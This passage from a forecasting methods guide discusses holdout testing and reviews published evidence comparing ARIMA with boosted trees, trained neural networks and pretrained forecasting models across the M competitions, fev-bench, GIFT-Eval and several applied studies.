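The cleanest protection against bias from selection is data that plays no part in it, such as the last 13 origins, which the shop can hold back to guard against leakage from tuning. The model still retrains every week during that period, but its design, including the tuning rule, stays fixed.

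Before running the test on the final period, the analyst should write down the one configuration to test, the baseline, the loss, the forecast steps to score and the significance test. If the analyst changes the model after seeing the result, the changed model has to be tested on new weeks of data, not on the same final period.

Thirteen overlapping origins provide only about as much information as three or four independent ones. With the shop's figures, the standard error over that period would be about 0.8 loaves, which is too large to confirm an advantage of half a loaf. The period can still be used to check whether a large gain in development disappears on new data. To judge smaller gains, the shop can freeze the model now, keep adding live forecasts every Sunday, and look at the result on a date fixed in advance.

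## What comparisons with ARIMA have found

In 2018, statistical methods such as ARIMA usually beat machine learning in published comparisons. By 2026, learned models trained on many series had the lowest average errors on the large benchmarks, and ARIMA did best mainly on short or noisy series. Many individual comparisons treated the models unequally, sometimes in ARIMA's favor.

### Results from 2018 to 2023

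Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, tested neural networks, regression trees and other learned models on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. As a group, the learned models did worse than eight statistical methods, including ARIMA, at every horizon. Each learned model trained on a single series of fewer than 150 values, which is very little data for a neural network.

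The M4 competition (2018) compared forecasting methods on 100,000 series. None of its six pure machine-learning entries beat the organisers' benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network that learned from many series at once, and its error was nearly 10 percent lower than the benchmark's.

In the M5 competition (2020), where teams forecast Walmart's sales, most of the top entries used LightGBM trained on many products together. The winner's error was about 22 percent lower than that of the best statistical benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. But only 7.5 percent of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

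*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2023) compared transformers with a linear model that forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. The linear model is close to the autoregressive part of ARIMA, but has separate weights for each future step. It beat the leading transformers of the time on nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin. Newer transformers have outperformed these linear models on the same data, so the result shows the need for strong baselines, but not that transformers are unsuited to forecasting.

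### fev-bench

The November 2026 version of fev-bench, a benchmark by Shchur and colleagues, has 100 tasks in seven fields, including energy, retail and cloud computing. It uses rolling origins, with up to 20 for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and only one for larger datasets such as M5, which has 30,490 series.

The table gives skill scores against the seasonal naive forecast, using MASE for point forecasts and the scaled quantile loss at nine levels for probabilistic forecasts. The times are medians for 100 series at one origin and include any training.

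| Model | Type | Point skill | Probabilistic skill | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 21.7% | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| PatchTST | Transformer trained on each task | 18.4% | 30.1% | 663.6 |
| Statistical ensemble | Several statistical models combined | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |
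| AutoARIMA | Statistical | 11.6% | 21.3% | 20.1 |
| AutoTheta | Statistical | 11.0% | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| AutoETS | Statistical | 2.3% | −26.8% | 3.5 |

Because these scores use geometric means, we can compare any two models directly. Chronos-2's point error was 0.645 times the seasonal naive forecast's and ARIMA's was 0.884 times, so Chronos-2's error was 27 percent lower than ARIMA's. CatBoost's error was 14 percent lower than ARIMA's, and PatchTST's was 8 percent lower.

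On probabilistic forecasts, CatBoost's lead over ARIMA shrinks to 2 percent, and ARIMA beats a randomly chosen rival on a random task 41 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for CatBoost. One likely reason is that ARIMA computes quantiles from its own estimate of the noise, while a boosted-tree model trained to forecast one number usually needs a separate step to produce them. If the shop plans to set safety stock from the forecasts, it should compare the two again.

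The benchmark handicaps ARIMA in three ways. The statistical models used at most the last 1,000 observations, which is almost three years of daily data but only six weeks of hourly data, while Chronos-2 could use 8,192. Shchur and colleagues also capped the season length at 200 steps. A day has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so ARIMA apparently could not model a daily cycle on 13 of the 100 tasks. On four other tasks, ARIMA exceeded the six-hour limit and received the seasonal naive forecast's score.

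The timeouts can't explain much of the gap. If ARIMA had done as well on those four tasks as Chronos-2 does on average, its point skill would rise from 11.6 to 13.1 percent. Its probabilistic skill would rise from 21.3 to 23.3 percent, just enough to pass CatBoost. The effect of the shorter history is harder to estimate.

Overlap with pretraining data could inflate the pretrained models' scores. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to declare any task whose data they trained on, and replace the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. This affected 28 tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10 for TimesFM 2.5 and none for Chronos-2. Removing the 10 tasks declared for models other than Moirai did not change the ranking. But the declarations are unverified, and most of the benchmark's authors also worked on Chronos-2, so independent confirmation would be useful.

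Shchur and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on the choice of tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recomputed the comparison. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as a confidence interval. On probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 beat every other model by a significant margin, while TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 were too close to rank.

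These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the method treats tasks as independent, though some use the same data at different frequencies. The electricity-transformer data, for example, supply four tasks, with frequencies from every 15 minutes to weekly. The gap between Chronos-2 and ARIMA is wide enough to remain clear with somewhat wider intervals.

### GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval, the benchmark that comes with its own training collection, has 97 tasks drawn from 144,000 series, according to *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026). Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, computed scores from its public result files as of July 2026. The figures are quantile losses divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, so lower is better:

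| Model | Relative quantile loss |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.490 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.516 |
| N-BEATS (neural network trained on each task) | 0.816 |
| DLinear (linear model from Zeng and colleagues) | 0.846 |
| DeepAR (recurrent network) | 0.853 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.912 |

On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2's loss is 47 percent lower than ARIMA's, a bigger gap than on fev-bench. GIFT-Eval also replaces ARIMA runs that take too long with the seasonal naive forecast, and Chen and Wang point out that the files don't show which runs were replaced. If ARIMA was replaced on a quarter of the tasks, its average on the others would be 0.88, still far behind Chronos-2.

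The gap between ARIMA and the networks trained on each task may be larger than it looks, because some of those networks forecast a single number instead of a range. Scoring one number as if it were all nine quantiles raises the loss by about 29 percent when the noise is normal, even if the number is the true median. The files don't show which networks this affects, but a correction of that size would move N-BEATS from 11 percent ahead of ARIMA to about 30 percent ahead.

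The leading pretrained models are much closer to each other in accuracy. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares a new pretrained model with Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Timer-S1 on all 97 tasks, and every confidence interval includes a tie. The new model's MASE was 1.3 percent higher than that of Chronos-2, with an interval from 1.3 percent lower to 4.1 percent higher. *TW3Cast* (2026) reports that the leaderboard had 129 complete entries on 14 September 2026. With so many entries scored on the same public data, luck must partly determine the order at the top.

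*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports the newest results. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, ranked first in most categories. On the short-horizon tasks, its error was 30 to 49 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's in all eight categories.

### Inflation and other macroeconomic series

Economists often have only one short series to forecast, which removes the main advantage of global models. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, forecast Canadian inflation using 172 months of data. Every model except ARIMA also had unemployment as an input. The test used an expanding window, with 57 forecasts at the shorter horizons and 45 at twelve months. These are the root mean squared errors in percentage points:

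| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.65 | 1.51 | 3.05 | 3.34 |

ARIMA was significantly better than all the learned models at forecasting one month ahead. Part of this lead comes from differencing. ARIMA forecast the change in inflation, whereas the trees forecast its level and so did poorly when inflation rose above anything in their training data. During the surge from January 2021 to June 2023, XGBoost's error was twice ARIMA's. Agyekum also refitted the recurrent networks only every three months but the trees at every step, which put the networks at a disadvantage.

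The twelve-month results favour the trees, but they are hard to believe. XGBoost's error is lower at twelve months than at six, and almost the same as at one month. Inflation peaked at 8.1 percent in June 2022. A year earlier, the highest rate in the data was 3.6 percent, so the trees' forecast for that month should have been about 4.5 points too low. If the trees had always forecast the highest rate seen so far, their errors in 2022 alone would give a root mean squared error of about 1.6 over the 45 test dates, compared with XGBoost's 0.94. This assumes that the test dates include all of 2022, as the sample period suggests.

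A missing gap would explain this, and might also explain the similar pattern for gradient boosting in Agyekum and Obese's US inflation study. Without the gap, a twelve-month forecast would be about as easy as a one-month forecast, which matches the table.

The significance tests have problems too. At three months, ARIMA has a lower error than XGBoost, but XGBoost is significantly better on the Diebold-Mariano test (p = 0.010). Both comparisons use squared errors, so they can't both be right for the same dates. Only the study's one-month result gives solid evidence about ARIMA.

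For the United States, Chen and Wang forecast inflation, industrial production and the Federal Reserve's interest rate up to twelve months ahead. They did not include ARIMA. The closest model to it was a LASSO regression, a linear model with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, which used 24 months of past values of all three series. They compared it with two small transformers with under 3,000 parameters each. All three models trained on data from 1960 onwards, with a refit every December, and the test covered 2020 to 2024. The figures are errors relative to the naive forecast, averaged over the three series and four horizons:

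| Model | 2020–2024 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Plain transformer | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| Transformer with 12-month patches | 0.987 | 1.052 |

The linear model, LASSO, won on average despite much less tuning. Chen and Wang tried 9 settings for LASSO and 192 for the patched transformer, and they designed the patched search after seeing the first test results. The patched model beat LASSO on industrial production at all four horizons and on inflation at three. It lost overall because of the interest rate, where its one-month error was 0.63 points compared with 0.25 for LASSO. LASSO and the plain transformer forecast the change from the latest value, while the patched model forecast the level. As in Canada, the choice between levels and changes mattered at least as much as the choice between linear models and networks.

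### Stock returns in Nepal

In *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation*, Malla, Kayastha and colleagues (2026) forecast the next day's return on Nepal's stock index. They tested on the last 20 percent of 6,393 trading days, refitting XGBoost every day. XGBoost's root mean squared error was 0.01345, 11 percent lower than ARIMA's 0.01518. XGBoost also predicted the direction of the market correctly on 65 percent of days, compared with 55 percent for ARIMA.

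The 11 percent figure overstates XGBoost's advantage. Malla and colleagues tried six versions of XGBoost, with 10, 20 or 30 past returns and either an expanding or a rolling window, and chose the best one by its test results. The six versions' errors averaged 0.01444, which is 5 percent below ARIMA's error, and the worst version's error was within 1 percent of ARIMA's. XGBoost also had measures of volatility and momentum as inputs, whereas ARIMA had only past returns. The significance tests that favored XGBoost don't account for the choice among six versions.

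Even so, the best version explains 21 percent of the variance of daily returns, which is extraordinarily high for a stock index. An illiquid market may be more predictable than a large one, because the prices of rarely traded shares react late. But ARIMA, which can capture the simplest form of that delay, did slightly worse than always forecasting the average return.

Another possible explanation is a leak through the most important input, a ten-day average return. If that average included the day being forecast, as a centred average does, it would contain information about the value to be predicted. Malla and colleagues state that all such inputs use only past data. Their ridge regression, a linear model that could easily exploit such a leak, had no skill, which counts against this explanation if ridge received the same inputs. Replacing all the data after an origin with random numbers would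 show whether there was a leak.

The comparison with neural networks is also inconsistent. XGBoost and a convolutional network have almost the same error on closing prices (30.7 and 31.0), but the paper reports $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.912. Nearly equal errors on the same dates must give nearly equal $R^2$ values.

### A contest on charging stations

*Forecasting Electric Vehicle Charging Station Occupancy* (Amara-Ouali, Goude and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to forecast how many plugs would be free or in use at 91 charging stations in Paris. Contestants had about seven and a half months of 15-minute data and forecast the next 20 days, or 1,920 steps, from a single origin.

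One of the three winning teams fitted a small ARIMA model to each series, with no seasonal terms and no information about the time of day. Its forecasts were almost flat lines, but ARIMA alone reached third place on the public leaderboard. The team's final combination gave ARIMA a weight of 0.40 and gave weights of 0.35 and 0.25 to two XGBoost models that used the time of day and the day of the week.

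A flat line probably did so well for several reasons. The contest scored absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median, and each station had only three plugs, so the median may have been the same for much of the day. One of the XGBoost models was recursive and used the last 20 values, or five hours, as inputs, so for almost all of the 20 days it was working from its own forecasts. The data also changed in late October 2020, when a software update and new pandemic restrictions arrived close together. The differenced ARIMA model started from the latest level, while the trees had learned partly from the earlier period.

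This is weak evidence for ARIMA in general. The contest had one forecast origin, so it was not a walk-forward test. The team also set its weights using public leaderboard scores, which covered part of the test period. In the middle of that period, the organisers split the points at random between the public and private scores, so a public point could be 15 minutes from a private one. Another winning team compared seasonal ARIMA with several learned models using time-series cross-validation and chose CatBoost.

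### Conditions that favour each side

For models that an analyst trains, the number of related series matters most. Learned models lost on M3, where each was trained on one series, and won on M5, where they could train on thousands of products together. In the Canadian study, the trees started with about 100 months of data and up to 35 inputs. A shop with 1,000 products is closer to M5, so a global boosted-tree model is a sensible candidate. For a shop with one product, ARIMA and exponential smoothing are better starting points.

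Pretrained forecasters weaken this rule because they have already learned from many other series. *Foundation or Formula?* tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 simulated series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations each and forecasts 12 steps ahead. These series can't have been in the model's training data. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length, whereas each classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error for at least one combination of process and length. The worst classical failures came with only two seasonal cycles of data.

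With a longer history of at least four seasonal cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data generated by a seasonal ARIMA process. This is the best possible case for ARIMA, because the true model was among its candidates and the researchers gave it the season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. On a series that grows and then levels off, the pretrained models wrongly forecast a decline beyond two years of monthly steps.

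TimesFM-3 had less of an advantage on real economic data. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, it was behind the best four entries from 2018 and about level with the fifth to seventh. On 101 macroeconomic series dated after the documented end of its training data, it was statistically level with the classical methods.

No model can improve much on the naive forecast for series close to random walks, such as share prices. Learned models can improve on it more when a series has strong patterns that a small linear model can't represent, such as a daily cycle that differs between weekdays and weekends.

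Outside variables help if they are available at the forecast origin. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with variables that change over time, Chronos-2's probabilistic skill was 47.0 percent with them and 40.9 percent without them. For TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model, the figures were 42.5 and 34.1 percent. Boosted trees can also use many variables without the analyst specifying how each one affects sales. But outside variables explain only part of the pretrained models' lead over ARIMA, because TiRex does not use them and still had twice ARIMA's probabilistic skill on the whole benchmark.

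ARIMA no longer has an advantage in computing time when there are many series. At fev-bench's median speeds, forecasting the shop's 1,000 products from 52 origins would take about three hours with automatic ARIMA on 16 processor cores and about seven minutes with Chronos-2 on one graphics card. By the same calculation, PatchTST would take four days, but this overstates the time the shop would need, because one global model can forecast all the products at each origin. For a single series, ARIMA takes seconds on any computer, without a graphics card.

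Licences can also rule out a model. The weights of TimesFM-3 are licensed only for non-commercial use, so the shop could not use them to plan its baking, however well the model did in the test.
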